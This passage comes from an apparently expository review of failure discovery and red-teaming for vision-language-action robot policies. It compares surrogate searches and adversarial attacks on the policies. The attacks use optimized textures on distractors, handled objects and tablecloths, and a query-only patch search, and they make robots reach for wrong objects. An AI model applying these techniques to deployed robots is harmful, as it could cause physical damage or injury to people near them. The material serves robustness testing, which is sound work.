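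The policies and the planners also fail differently. A planner reports when it finds no path, and in tests on a real arm with three or five boxes, the planning system safely ended the attempt. The VLA models often slowed down near a box, drifted into it, and then oscillated or got stuck. Task success is always zero in an infeasible scene, so a tester should record whether the robot stopped before contact.

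## RoboMD, FATE-VLA and RoboART: predicting which scenes will fail

The searches in Eva-VLA and RedVLA can test a scene only by running the policy in it, which is slow. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one evaluation in SIMPLER takes about 83 seconds. At that rate, one 500-rollout Eva-VLA search would take 11.5 hours, and a search for each of LIBERO's 40 tasks would take 19 days on a single machine.

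Testing on real robots is even slower, because a person has to reset the objects after every attempt. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, ran 2,331 real trials to cover three tasks and three factors: object position on an 11-by-11 grid, table height, and camera viewpoint.

A tester can save rollouts by training a *surrogate model*, a small and fast model that predicts the result of a rollout from a description of the scene. The usual procedure is:

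1. Run the policy in a few dozen scenes and record the results.
2. Fit the surrogate to those results.
3. Let the surrogate predict the outcome in many untried scenes, which takes almost no time.
4. Run the policy in the most useful of those scenes, add the result to the data, and return to step 2.

The most useful scene to test depends on the goal. Liao and colleagues wanted an accurate map of performance across all scenes, so they favor scenes where a trial would most reduce the surrogate's uncertainty. With a budget of 100 trials, this typically saved 20 to 40 trials compared with random testing. Someone looking for failures would instead choose scenes where the surrogate predicts failure, but the search may then stay near the first failures it finds.

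### FATE-VLA's score

In FATE-VLA (June 2026), Kanwal and colleagues dealt with this by also rewarding scenes that differ from those already tried. The task was to pick up an object in SIMPLER. Each scene contained only the target, which was one of seven objects, such as a carrot, a spoon or a sponge. The search varied the choice of object, its position and its orientation. Because there were no distractors, the results show which targets and target positions are hard, but not which clutter makes the task harder.

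The surrogate is a random forest, a collection of 150 decision trees. Each tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the scene, and the forest averages their answers into a probability of failure, p_fail. In each round, a program generates candidate scenes, some of them near earlier failures, and gives each one the score

score = α · p_fail + (1 − α) · d.

Here d is the distance from the candidate to the nearest scene already tried, rescaled to run from 0 for the closest candidate to 1 for the farthest. The weight α changes during the search:

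α = min(0.85, i/N),

where i is the number of the current test and N is the total. The experiments used 200 tests, so α is 0.5 at test 100 and reaches its limit of 0.85 at test 170. The search explores at first and later concentrates on likely failures.

Suppose candidate A has a predicted failure probability of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2, while candidate B has 0.4 and 0.9. At a weight of 0.5, B scores higher, with 0.65 against 0.50 for A. At a weight of 0.85, A scores higher, with 0.71 against 0.475 for B. Their scores are equal at a weight of about 0.64, so A would score higher from test 128 onward.

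Kanwal and colleagues also tried a version without a weight, which runs the most distant candidate that the forest predicts will fail. They compared both versions with random scenes and with a method that uses distance alone. The table shows median failure rates over ten runs. EO-1 and GR00T-N1.6 are two more VLA models.

| Policy | Random | Distance only | Sorting version | Weighted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
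| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% | 59.6% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% | 62.8% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 68.8% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 97.5% |

For GR00T-N1.6, success fell from 64.4% in random scenes to 34.7% with the sorting version and 37.2% with the weighted formula.

These rates don't have the selection problem of searches like Eva-VLA's, because the program chose each scene before running the policy in it and counted every rollout. The surrogate must therefore have learned something about where these policies fail. Distance alone raised the failure rate by at most 1.5 percentage points, so nearly all of the gain came from the predictions.

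It is less clear what the forest learned. If GR00T-N1.6 usually failed to pick up spoons and sponges, the forest could raise the failure rate just by choosing those objects more often, wherever they were placed. There is some sign of this, since the sorting version found failures on about six of the seven objects, while random testing usually found them on all seven. Failure rates for each object would show how much position matters.

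### Varied failures

Kanwal and colleagues also measured how varied the failures were, because a tester who already knows that a policy drops the spoon at the far left of the table learns little from 50 more scenes like it. One measure is the share of objects with at least one failure. Another is the share of the robot's workspace, divided into small regions, that the failed rollouts covered.

For GR00T-N1.6, this coverage rose from 78.2% with random testing to 83.0% with the sorting version. Kanwal and colleagues interpret this as evidence of more diverse failures, but the sorting version also had nearly twice as many failures (about 131 per run instead of 71), and more failures would cover more regions even if they were no more varied. For π0, the weighted version had about 147 failures to random testing's 108 but covered almost the same share of the workspace (72.7% and 72.1%), so its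 failures were probably more concentrated. A fair comparison would use the same number of failures from each method.

Variety among the tested scenes may also help a search find failures. Parashar and colleagues tested RT-1-X, an earlier VLA model, on grasping and lifting an object in SIMPLER. They described each scene with 19 numbers, including the positions of objects, the distractors and the camera pose. They could test only 110 scenes, 50 initial ones and 60 chosen by the search. Their method first looks for scenes unlike those already tried, then runs the ones with high predicted failure. Without the first step, it did no better than random testing.

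This is compatible with FATE-VLA, where distance alone achieved almost nothing, because exploration can be useless by itself and still give a surrogate the examples it needs, especially when only 50 scenes represent a 19-dimensional space. Parashar and colleagues also observed that visual clutter was the main cause of the failures they found. This fits the results on random clutter, but it isn't a controlled comparison because the camera and the objects moved at the same time.

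*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes variety in the quantity that its search maximizes. Its method, Q-DEG, uses no surrogate and runs the policy four times in every scene. It varies 25 numbers that set the position of every object in a LIBERO-Spatial scene, the camera pose, the position of the light, the table's color and the color of reflections. This is close to a joint search over placement and texture, but it doesn't change the objects' surfaces.

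Q-DEG sorts scenes by how the policy responds to them. At the start of a rollout, it reads the activations of the policy's last layer before the action output, compresses them to two numbers, and uses these to assign the scene to one of 10,000 grid cells. Each cell's score is the highest failure rate found in it, and the search maximizes the sum of these scores. A scene with a 50% failure rate adds 0.5 to the total if its cell was empty, but adds nothing if the cell already holds a scene with a 75% failure rate.

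CMA-ES, the optimizer from Eva-VLA, proposes the scenes. Used alone to maximize failure, it found about as many failing scenes as Q-DEG on two of three policies, but its scenes clustered around a few configurations. On the third, π0.5, Q-DEG found more. Zhao and colleagues measured variety by comparing the scenes' camera images. Since the camera and the light also move, two images can look very different even if every object is in the same place, so the comparison doesn't show that Q-DEG's object placements were more varied.

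They also set aside some scenes from each method and reran the policies in them, four times each. Most searches don't include this kind of retest.

| Policy | Success in random method's scenes | Success in CMA-ES scenes | Success in Q-DEG scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 77% | 55% | 38% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56% | 46% | 47% |
| π0-FAST (a variant of π0) | 29% | 28% | 55% |

The search for varied failures also found the hardest scenes for π0.5, but for π0-FAST it found much easier scenes than the other two methods did.

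Q-DEG guards against infeasible scenes in an unusual way. It gives a scene a score of zero if the policy fails all four rollouts, because the task may be impossible there. A separate program also moves objects by the smallest amount needed to keep the instruction true, for example when it refers to the bowl "next to the plate". The scoring rule is a serious drawback for anyone interested in the worst case. A feasible scene with a 90% failure rate has a 66% chance of failing all four rollouts, so the search would usually discard it. A scene with a failure rate of only 10% has a 34% chance of at least one failure, which is enough for it to count as a failing scene.

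The safeguard does address a real problem. When Zhao and colleagues sampled all 25 numbers evenly over their full ranges, the policies failed consistently in most scenes. Across 800 scenes, π0-FAST never both succeeded and failed in the same scene.

### RoboMD's search through labeled rollouts

Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) reduced the number of rollouts further in *RoboMD*. Once they had a set of rollouts labeled as successes or failures, they searched without running the robot.

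The cube-lifting experiment used 21 variations: different colors for the cube, table and robot, different sizes for the cube and table, and different lighting. Some change textures, but none adds or moves a distractor.

The first step is to train an *embedding*, a network that turns each input into a list of numbers so that related inputs end up close together. Its input is a camera image and a short text such as "Change the can color to red." Its output is 512 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. For two rollouts at distance d from each other, the training loss is

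- d, if both succeeded or both failed;
- max(0, m − d), if one succeeded and the other failed.

The constant m is a margin. If m is 1, two failures at a distance of 0.6 have a loss of 0.6, which training reduces by pulling them together. A success and a failure at the same distance have a loss of 0.4, which training reduces by pushing them apart until the distance is 1. The network also learns to classify each rollout as a success or a failure.

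Next, a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward, moves through this space. Each of its actions is a point. The program looks up the labeled rollout nearest to that point and assumes that the outcome would be the same. The reward is

- K_f / (1 + penalty) − 5n, if that rollout failed;
- −K_s / (T · (1 + penalty)), if it succeeded.

The penalty grows with the distance from the labeled rollouts. n is the number of times the agent has just repeated itself, T is the length of the search episode, and K_f and K_s are constants. If K_f were 100, an exact match with a failed rollout would earn 100 points the first time and 95 after one repeat, while a point with a penalty of 1 would earn 50. The agent therefore learns to look for failures while staying near the labeled rollouts and varying its choices.

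### RoboMD against vision-language models

Sagar and colleagues tested the agent on 500 pairs of rollouts, each with one success and one failure. The agent had to rank the failed rollout as more likely to fail. They gave general vision-language models the same kind of comparison, using videos and a description of the policy and the task.

| Method | Lift | Square | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
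| RoboMD | 82.3% | 84.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 57.4% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 44.0% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.0% | 36.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 32.0% | 24.6% | 57.4% |

RoboMD clearly did best, but the baselines are weak, and most of their scores are below the 50% that guessing would give. Reversing Qwen2-VL's answers on Square would have given it about 75%, so it may have misread which of the two videos it was supposed to pick. The baseline models are also old by now, and newer ones might do better.

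More importantly, RoboMD was trained on labeled rollouts of the policy under test, while the vision-language models were given at most five examples. The results show that such data is valuable, but not that the search agent is. The comparison leaves out the classifier for success and failure that the embedding network already contains. If that classifier alone scored 80%, the agent would be unnecessary for this purpose. The agent can even make predictions worse. With a different learning algorithm, SAC, average accuracy was only 52%.

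Accuracy on variations absent from the training data ranged from 61% to 80% across four simulated tasks. With 21 variations, 61% is not clearly better than guessing.

RoboMD ranks variations by how readily its agent chooses them, which Sagar and colleagues interpret as the likelihood of failure. But the agent can earn plenty of reward by favoring one of two variations that are equally likely to cause failure, so a higher rank doesn't necessarily mean a higher failure rate. In four simulated comparisons, a red table and a black table caused failures equally often, but the agent always ranked the red one higher. Sagar and colleagues counted these rankings as consistent with the true results.

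### A predicted failure and an executed one

RoboMD's agent "finds" a failure by choosing a point whose nearest labeled rollout was a failure. It doesn't run the policy at that point, so the failure is only a prediction. Sagar and colleagues acknowledge that some points don't correspond to any physically possible scene. To confirm a prediction, someone has to build the scene and run the policy in it several times. FATE-VLA runs the policy in every scene it selects, but only once.

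A prediction can also be right about the failure but wrong about how it happens. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests world models, networks that predict what will happen as a robot acts. In one of its examples, the policy failed while placing an object, but the world model predicted a failure while the robot was carrying it. An engineer who relied on that prediction might try to fix the wrong part of the policy. RoboMD predicts only success or failure, so it couldn't distinguish reaching for the wrong target from stalling.

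### RoboART's edited photographs

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) also predicts failures without running the robot in the new scene, but its method, RoboART, doesn't need labeled failures. RoboART assumes that a policy will do badly on unfamiliar inputs.

RoboART starts with real camera images from the beginning of ordinary attempts. An image-editing model changes them according to a written request, such as adding a black trash can at the edge of the mat. It makes four versions of each image, and a vision-language model picks the best one or rejects them all. The policy then processes the edited images, and RoboART extracts the policy's internal embedding of each. The *anomaly score* of an image is the average distance from its embedding to the most similar embeddings of normal images.

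The predicted success rate is 1 minus the share of edited images that score above a threshold. Majumdar and colleagues set the threshold so that the same calculation on normal images gives the policies' actual success rate under normal conditions, about 65%. This means about 35% of normal images score above the threshold. If 80 of 100 images scored above it after a trash can was added, the predicted success rate would be 20%.

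They tested this on two grasping policies trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations. One was an ordinary diffusion policy, which generates movements from random noise. The other was a hybrid that also uses a motion planner when the arm is far from any object. They made twelve changes to the scene: three colors of light, three table colors, four added distractors (two trash cans, a laptop and a candle), a person standing near the table, and a different table height. They measured the true success rates in more than 500 trials on a real arm, with at least 20 for each policy and change.

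| Policy | Average error in predicted success rate | Rank correlation with true results |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 10 percentage points | 0.8 |
| Diffusion | 19 percentage points | 0.7 |

Some of RoboART's correct predictions were not obvious. For example, it predicted that changing the table's height would affect one policy far more than having a person near the table. Changing the height by a few centimeters cut the policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference.

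Majumdar and colleagues say that both errors are roughly within the noise of 20 trials, but that is true only of the hybrid policy's 10-point error. If the true success rate is 50%, a measurement from 20 trials will be off by about 9 points on average, so even perfect predictions would appear to be off by about that much. The 19-point error is about twice as large and must come partly from the predictions.

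The method is also sensitive to its settings, mainly the number of normal images and how many of the nearest ones are included in the average. The paper reports different settings for the two policies, and each gives the lowest or tied-lowest error among those in its appendix. With other settings, the hybrid policy's error rises as high as 23 points, and the rank correlation for the diffusion policy falls as low as 0.17. If the hardware results guided the choice of settings, the reported errors are too optimistic for a new policy, whose settings would have to be chosen without hardware trials.

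In a separate test, Majumdar and colleagues ran the anomaly detector on real photographs of the changed scenes instead of edited ones. The errors were 20 and 21 points. For the diffusion policy, they first had to raise the threshold because the original one flagged most of the images. They used about 20 images per change in this test rather than 100, so larger errors are to be expected.

RoboART averages its prediction over all the edited images rather than searching for the worst position of a distractor. The request specifies a trash can at the edge of the mat, and the image editor sets its exact position. One could rank placements by the anomaly scores of individual images, but the hardware trials didn't test whether such a ranking would be right.

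### Failures each method would miss

For different reasons, all three methods can miss a small region of scenes where the policy fails. If none of the first rollouts fall in that region, a surrogate trained on them gets no examples of those failures and may not predict them.

FATE-VLA might still reach the region through its distance term, and the surrogate would then learn from any failure there. RoboMD can't recover this way because its labels are fixed before the search begins. If a bad scene's nearest labeled neighbor was a success, RoboMD will treat the scene as safe no matter how long the agent searches. It may recognize a new shade of a color that has caused failures before, but it can't find a failure unlike any in its data.

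RoboART could flag such a failure, since it detects unfamiliar inputs rather than known failures. But it tests only the changes that someone thinks to request, and it uses only the first image of each attempt. An object that causes trouble only when the gripper gets close may look harmless in that image. The patches under the target in *One Patch, Many Policies* seemed to cause trouble in this way. Majumdar and colleagues also point out that the method can't detect changes that don't show in the image, such as a heavier object.

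Sagar and colleagues object more generally that unusual scenes don't always cause failures and that policies also fail in familiar ones. Both points are surely true, but their evidence comes from two small image networks that recognized failures poorly. They did not test a detector like RoboART's, which uses the policy's own embedding.

RoboART may also miss failures that occur because the policy doesn't react to a change. In LIBERO-PRO, the arm followed nearly the same path after the target had moved. If the policy's embedding also stays nearly the same, RoboART will predict normal performance. It could miss a bottle in the arm's way for the same reason. This might not happen often, because an embedding can change even when the arm's movements don't, just as π0.5's attention followed a moved object although its movements did not. Hardware trials with obstacles in the arm's path would be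 a good test, but the four distractors in RoboART's trials were not chosen to block the arm.

FATE-VLA's surrogate takes only the target's identity, position and orientation as input, so it can't learn anything about clutter. Distractors could be added to the input, but each needs two numbers for position, one for rotation and one for identity, so five would add 20 numbers. Parashar and colleagues' SIMPLER test had about that many variables, and a surrogate without exploration did no better there than random testing after 110 scenes.

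With that many numbers, a surrogate may be most useful for making a shortlist. It could score 5,000 arrangements of clutter in seconds, and the tester could then run the policy ten times in each of the 50 with the worst scores. This takes 500 rollouts, the same as one full Eva-VLA search, and gives a measured failure rate for every scene on the shortlist.

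## Optimized textures on distractors and on the target object

Surrogate models work poorly once a scene takes about 20 numbers to describe, and a color texture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. At 83 seconds per test, as in SIMPLER, testing a change to each value once would take about six months, so most texture searches are white-box and follow gradients instead.

### Drawing one object with a second renderer

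The usual robot simulators can't supply the whole gradient, because they draw images in a way that gives no derivative of a pixel with respect to the texture. The main studies of object textures all get around this in the same way. The simulator runs as usual and draws the scene. A second program, called a *differentiable renderer*, draws only the object whose surface is to change, in the same pose and from the same camera. The policy then receives the combined image

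I = M · I_diff + (1 − M) · I_sim,

where M is 1 at pixels that show the object and 0 elsewhere.

Suppose one pixel on the object gets 70% of its color from one texture point and 30% from its neighbor. If the policy's gradient at that pixel is 0.2, the gradients at the two texture points are 0.14 and 0.06. The optimizer sums such contributions from all pixels and many images, then adjusts the texture.

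The two renderers' images have to match, or the optimizer will exploit differences that don't exist in the real scene. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) copied the object's pose, the camera and the lighting from the simulator at every step. With the original textures, OpenVLA's failure rate in the combined images was within 1.2 percentage points of its rate in the simulator's own images. The optimized textures made OpenVLA fail in 88% of rollouts, but only 77% when the lighting wasn't matched and 66% when the pose and camera weren't matched.

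### A mustard bottle that draws the gripper

In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) optimize only the texture of a distractor, a mustard bottle, over many different positions of the bottle and the gripper. Their policy, a small image network (ResNet18) trained by reinforcement learning to bring the gripper to a can of tomato soup, is much simpler than a VLA model. It takes no instruction and doesn't grasp anything.

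The main loss rewards movement toward the bottle:

L_pose = (1 − cos θ) + 0.1 · d.

Here d is the distance from the gripper to the bottle after the policy's next action, and θ is the angle between the direction the gripper then faces and the direction to the bottle. Direction affects the loss far more than distance does. With d in meters, an action that leaves the gripper 40 cm away and facing 60° off has a loss of 0.5 + 0.04 = 0.54, while one that leaves it 38 cm away and 20° off has a loss of about 0.10.

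A second loss uses a *saliency map*, which estimates how strongly each region of the image influences the policy's action. The loss is the average saliency on the soup can minus the average on the bottle, so minimizing it shifts influence from the can to the bottle.

The table shows averages over five ranges of starting distance, with 500 episodes in each. Every episode began from a position where the policy could normally reach the can.

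| What the texture was optimized for | Gripper misses the can | Gripper goes to the bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Movement toward the bottle, and attention | 81.8% | 80.4% |
| Movement toward the bottle only | 79.4% | 78.1% |
| Attention only | 75.6% | 73.8% |
| Any change in the action, and less attention to the can | 15.2% | 0.04% |

With the full method, almost every failure was a wrong-target reach. Adding the attention loss to the movement loss gains only about two percentage points, which could easily be chance in a single optimization run. The attention loss alone works nearly as well, which is more interesting because it suggests that making the policy attend to the bottle is almost enough to send the gripper there.

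The last row is the most informative. Lee and colleagues included it to show that an untargeted loss is weak, which they attribute to the camera's position on the gripper's wrist. A texture that merely disturbs the action soon turns the camera away from the bottle, and the policy recovers. The row is also a control, because a bottle of the same shape with a different optimized pattern drew the gripper in only 1 of 2,500 episodes. So neither the bottle's shape nor its strange-looking surface can explain the 80%.

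(The wrist camera also sees the bottle from constantly changing distances, so they optimized the texture for distant views before close ones, which added about seven percentage points.)

The texture also worked on policies with other image networks. The gripper went to the bottle in 71% of episodes with ResNet34, 60% with VGG16 and 57% with Inception-v3, compared with 79% for the original network in the same test. These policies all learned to reach for the same can, so this transfer is easier than transfer to a policy trained on other data for other tasks.

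The real-robot tests used a Fetch robot and printed textures for a cube and a cylinder instead of a bottle. Each object had 30 trials in each of two setups. A trial counted as a reach if the gripper came within 10 cm of the object.

| Robot's target | Textured object | Went to the textured object | Missed its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can | Cube | 60% | 73% |
| Soup can | Cylinder | 73% | 77% |
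| Cube | Cube | 50% | 60% |
| Cube | Cylinder | 53% | 63% |

In simulation, the same objects drew the gripper in 72% to 76% of episodes, so much of the effect remains when the textures are printed and seen in real light. With 30 trials, each figure could be off by 15 percentage points or more. The results don't include a plain cube or cylinder, which matters most in the third row, where the distractor has the target's shape. But the cylinder drew the gripper as often there as the cube, so confusion of similar shapes probably isn't the main cause.

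### Repainting the object the robot has to handle

In Tex3D, Chen and colleagues put the texture on the object the robot has to handle. A distractor can leave the camera's view, but the robot must approach this object to do its task. The attack doesn't move anything in the scene or change the object's shape. They tested it against OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 on LIBERO.

The optimizer maximizes the difference between the policy's action with the new texture and its action with the old one, summed over the rollout. Not all moments matter equally. A small error while the arm crosses the table is easy to correct, but the same error as the gripper closes can lose the object. To find the important frames, a separate image network turns each frame into a list of numbers, and a program measures how fast these numbers change (v) and how abruptly that speed changes (a). After both are rescaled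 to run from 0 to 1, the score of frame t is the larger of the two, s_t = max(v_t, a_t), and its weight is

w_t = exp(s_t/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ),

where the sum runs over all frames and τ controls how uneven the weights are. If τ is 0.5, a frame with a score of 1 counts about five times as much as one with a score of 0.2.

In a published example, the weight peaks at 0.90 during the grasp, compared with 0.37 while the arm reaches for the object and 0.20 at the start and end. The formula's weights add up to 1 over the whole rollout, so these values are probably rescaled. The weighting helps, but most of the effect remains without it. OpenVLA failed in 88% of rollouts with the full method, 82% with equal weights and 74% with random weights.

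The other idea is to color the object by *vertex*. A simulated object is a mesh of triangles, and a vertex is a corner where triangles meet. The optimizer chooses one color per vertex, and each point inside a triangle gets a weighted average of the colors at its three corners. If the corners have red values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, a point with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gets 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.40. A mesh with 2,000 vertices would need 6,000 numbers instead of 196,608. The patterns are smooth, and Chen and colleagues expected them to be less specific to one network.

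The table shows average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites, with 50 trials per task. In the "steered" version, the optimizer pulls the actions toward a prescribed sequence that would take the gripper to another object.

| Policy | Original texture | Random noise | Optimized | Optimized, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 76.0% | 79.3% |
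| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 71.8% | 73.3% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 69.3% | 71.2% |

The highest rate for any suite was 96.7%, for OpenVLA on the Spatial suite with the steered version.

They also painted the objects plain green, red, yellow or blue. On average, this raised OpenVLA's failure rate by three to six percentage points and OpenVLA-OFT's by two to four. This control addresses the objection that recoloring can make a task infeasible, since instructions in the Spatial suite ask for a "black bowl" and the bowl may no longer be black. But painting objects red raised OpenVLA's failure rate on that suite only from 15.6% to 23.2%, so a mismatch between color and instruction can explain only a small part of the 96.7% failure rate.

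It is less clear how the robots failed. Even for the steered version, the failure rate includes every unfinished task, wherever the gripper went. The actions were close to the prescribed ones on average, so the robots probably did sometimes reach for the wrong target. Lee and colleagues tallied where the gripper ended up, and doing the same here would show how often the steering worked.

The textures transferred well between related policies. A texture optimized on OpenVLA made OpenVLA-OFT fail in 62% to 71% of rollouts, depending on the suite. π0.5, which has a different design, failed in 28% to 37% of rollouts, compared with its usual 3%.

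The experimenters 3D-printed the objects with and without the optimized textures and ran 100 trials of each task on a real Franka arm with a single camera. The arm failed in about 67% of trials with the textured objects, even when the experimenters shifted their positions, and in 41% to 57% with flat patches. This is good evidence that changes of position weaken a texture wrapped around an object less than they weaken a flat patch. But this comparison between attacks leaves out how often the arm dropped or missed the untextured prints, so it doesn't show how much of the 67% the texture caused.

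### One texture for ten tasks

Tex3D needs a new texture for each task. Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked in *UniTexture* whether a single texture could disrupt a whole suite of tasks. They optimized each texture on images from all ten tasks in a suite, with separate textures for each policy (OpenVLA and π0.5) and each LIBERO suite (Spatial and Goal).

The texture goes on either the plate or the bowl, never both. In the Spatial suite, every task is to put a bowl on the plate, so the painted object is always either the one the robot carries or its destination. In the Goal suite, the same plate and bowl are on the table in every task, but only two of the ten tasks involve the plate and only five involve the bowl. In the other tasks, the painted object is a distractor.

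Dai and colleagues aimed for one error, a constant upward command to the gripper. OpenVLA selects each of the seven numbers in an action from a list, so the loss for OpenVLA falls as the probability of the largest upward value rises. π0.5 generates a chunk of movements from noise. The loss for π0.5 uses only the vertical movement and falls as that movement gets closer to the largest upward value at every step of the chunk. The table shows success rates, with 100 rollouts per setting.

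| Policy and suite | Normal images | Noise on plate | Noise on bowl | Optimized plate | Optimized bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 84% | 80% | 53% | 53% | 25% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 80% | 67% | 62% | 58% | 29% |
| π0.5, Spatial | 99% | 97% | 98% | 33% | 40% |
| π0.5, Goal | 97% | 97% | 95% | 77% | 72% |

Optimized textures lowered the average success rate across policies, suites and objects from 90.0% to 48.4%. Random noise alone lowered it to about 81%, so the optimization accounts for roughly 33 points of the 42-point drop. Nearly all of the loss from noise comes from OpenVLA, while noise on the plate or bowl hardly affects π0.5.

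With the optimized plate, π0.5's success rate in the Goal suite fell by exactly 20 percentage points. It would fall by the same amount if the policy always failed on the two tasks that involve the plate and never failed on the others. If that is what happened, the texture had no effect as a distractor. This remains a guess, because Dai and colleagues break the results down by task only for the Spatial suite, where success fell in every task. Checking would be easy and would show whether a texture has to be on an object the robot handles to cause failures.

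The drop in success depended heavily on which error the optimizer aimed for. With the texture on the plate in the Spatial suite, π0.5's success fell to 33% when the optimizer pushed the gripper up and to between 38% and 68% when it pushed sideways, toward the camera or away from it. When it pushed down, success stayed at 91%. Dai and colleagues point out that the gripper has to go down anyway to reach the objects. But the downward shift was also only about a quarter of the upward one, so the test doesn't show that a strong downward push would be harmless.

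OpenVLA failed without making the intended error. With the optimized bowl in the Spatial suite, its average shift was slightly *downward*, yet success fell to 25%. A bowl texture optimized for the Goal suite lowered success to 24%, and one optimized on π0.5 lowered it to 26%. Since three textures made for different purposes reduced success to about the same level, the effect probably depends on something they share and not on being tailored to one policy. OpenVLA's textures barely transferred to π0.5, which still succeeded in 92% to 97% of rollouts with them.

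This seems to conflict with Tex3D, where textures optimized on OpenVLA made π0.5 fail about a third of the time. Tex3D's smooth per-vertex coloring may transfer better than a texture whose pixels can each vary freely, or textures made for a single task may be stronger.

Dai and colleagues also used the second renderer during the tests, pasting the painted object into each image the policy received. They matched the renderer's lighting to the simulator's, and redrawing the objects with their original textures lowered the success rate by only about two percentage points. Part of the optimized textures' effect could still come from details that only this renderer produces. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on the simulator's ordinary images.

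### Random patterns and optimized ones

A random pattern of the same strength and coarseness would be a fairer control for a smooth optimized texture than noise. A policy usually shrinks its camera images before processing them, which partly averages out the fine speckles of noise but preserves broad patches of color.

In *RefCloth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used such a control for a tablecloth. The cloth measures 60 by 40 cm, doesn't affect the physics and stays in the same place. They optimized its pattern, a grid of 33 by 33 colors, on OpenVLA-OFT with images from only four tasks. They then tested the finished cloth on π0 and π0.5, neither of which they had used in the optimization. The controls were three random cloths with the same average and maximum change in color as the optimized one, and almost the same smoothness.

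| Policy | No cloth | Plain cloth | Random cloths | Optimized cloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 89.8% | 75.8% | 56.0% | 13.3% |
| π0.5 | 94.0% | 92.8% | 86.4% | 49.0% |

For π0.5, the arrangement of the colors clearly matters much more than their strength. π0 is more fragile. Even the plain cloth lowered its success rate, mostly in the Long suite, where it fell from 79% to 43%. Only about 43 of the 76 percentage points that π0 lost with the optimized texture depend on the optimized arrangement, which would not be apparent without the plain and random cloths for comparison.

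In some of these failures, the robot reached cleanly for the wrong object. With a plain cloth, π0.5 put the ketchup in the basket as instructed, but with the optimized cloth in the same starting scene, it put in a carton of milk. The optimizer had only maximized the change in OpenVLA-OFT's internal features, without specifying a wrong object. A texture can therefore make a policy choose another object without covering or resembling one.

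In *DMT-Attack*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared optimized textures with random natural-looking ones. The textures come from an image generator and are meant for tablecloths, but in the tests each one filled the same upper-left region of the image. The researchers chose the best of four candidate textures on one set of starting positions and measured its effect on others, so the selection can't have inflated the result by much. Of the rollouts that the policies completed with a plain color in that region, 19.7% failed with random natural-looking textures and 57.9% failed with optimized ones.

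π0.5 appears in four of these studies, so its failure rates can stand side by side.

| Study | Textured surface | Random texture | Optimized texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Object to be handled | 7% | 69% |
| Dai and colleagues | Plate or bowl | 3% | 45% |
| Liu and colleagues | Tablecloth | 14% | 51% |
| Xia and colleagues | Fixed region of the image | 8% | 46% |

The suites and the policy's training differ between rows, so the rows are weak evidence of which surface is the most dangerous. But the gap between the columns is large in every row, as it was between random and optimized placement in Eva-VLA. π0.5 tolerates unusual surfaces well unless they have been optimized.

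Policies do not always tolerate random patterns. In Tex3D, a random pattern covering only the handled object raised π0's failure rate by 6 percentage points. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu and colleagues laid a random 25 cm patch under a task object, which raised the rate by 17 points. The random tablecloths raised it by 20 points compared with a plain cloth. Larger patterns may be worse for this policy, although the three studies used different copies of it.

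### How ordinary the surfaces look

A texture that nobody would paint on a bottle is mainly of interest for security. For a scene to be plausible in a home, its textures have to resemble those of things people own.

Lee and colleagues and Dai and colleagues put no limit on the colors, so their optimizers could choose any pattern. Chen and colleagues allowed each color value to change by at most 16, 32 or 64 steps out of 255, and also tried a version that penalized any departure from the original texture. Failure rates rose with the limit, but even the smallest limit, about 6% of the color range, caused a sharp increase. They describe the most tightly constrained textures as nearly imperceptible. If so, a search for visibly strange objects would miss them. Slight fading on an ordinary object is unlikely to cause failures, since fading doesn't arrange the colors the way an optimizer does, but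 these results don't rule it out.

Xia and colleagues used the image generator to keep their textures natural, then tested them with an automatic detector of unusual scenes, set to flag about 5% of normal scenes. It flagged 45% of scenes with their textures, compared with 97.5% to 100% of scenes with patches made by earlier white-box methods. This is an improvement, but still about nine times the rate for normal scenes. On another measure, the distance from a collection of ordinary photographs, the optimized textures scored 0.39 and random natural textures 0.16, where lower is more natural. The textures evidently had to look somewhat less natural to cause failures.

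These are all computed scores. A tester who cares about accidents would rather know whether any real tablecloth or label has the same effect. One way to find out would be to run the policy with a few thousand photographed fabrics and packages, then rerun the worst ones. None of these studies did that. The closest test used random natural textures, which were mostly harmless for π0.5.

### Searching without gradients

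Someone who can't see a policy's weights can use a texture optimized on an open model, as with the tablecloth, or query the policy itself. The best evidence that querying can work comes from flat patches. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched for a patch using only the actions that the policy returned.

Their method also relies on an image generator. Such generators work on a compressed description of an image, called a *latent*, and turn noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps. Han and colleagues start from an ordinary picture, add noise to its latent, and let the generator clean it up again. After each step they nudge the latent toward pictures that make the policy output a chosen action, such as standing still. To find the direction of the nudge g, they try K random variations of the latent, paste the resulting pictures into stored camera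 images, ask the policy for its actions, and compute

g = (1/K) · Σ (L_k − b) · c · ε_k.

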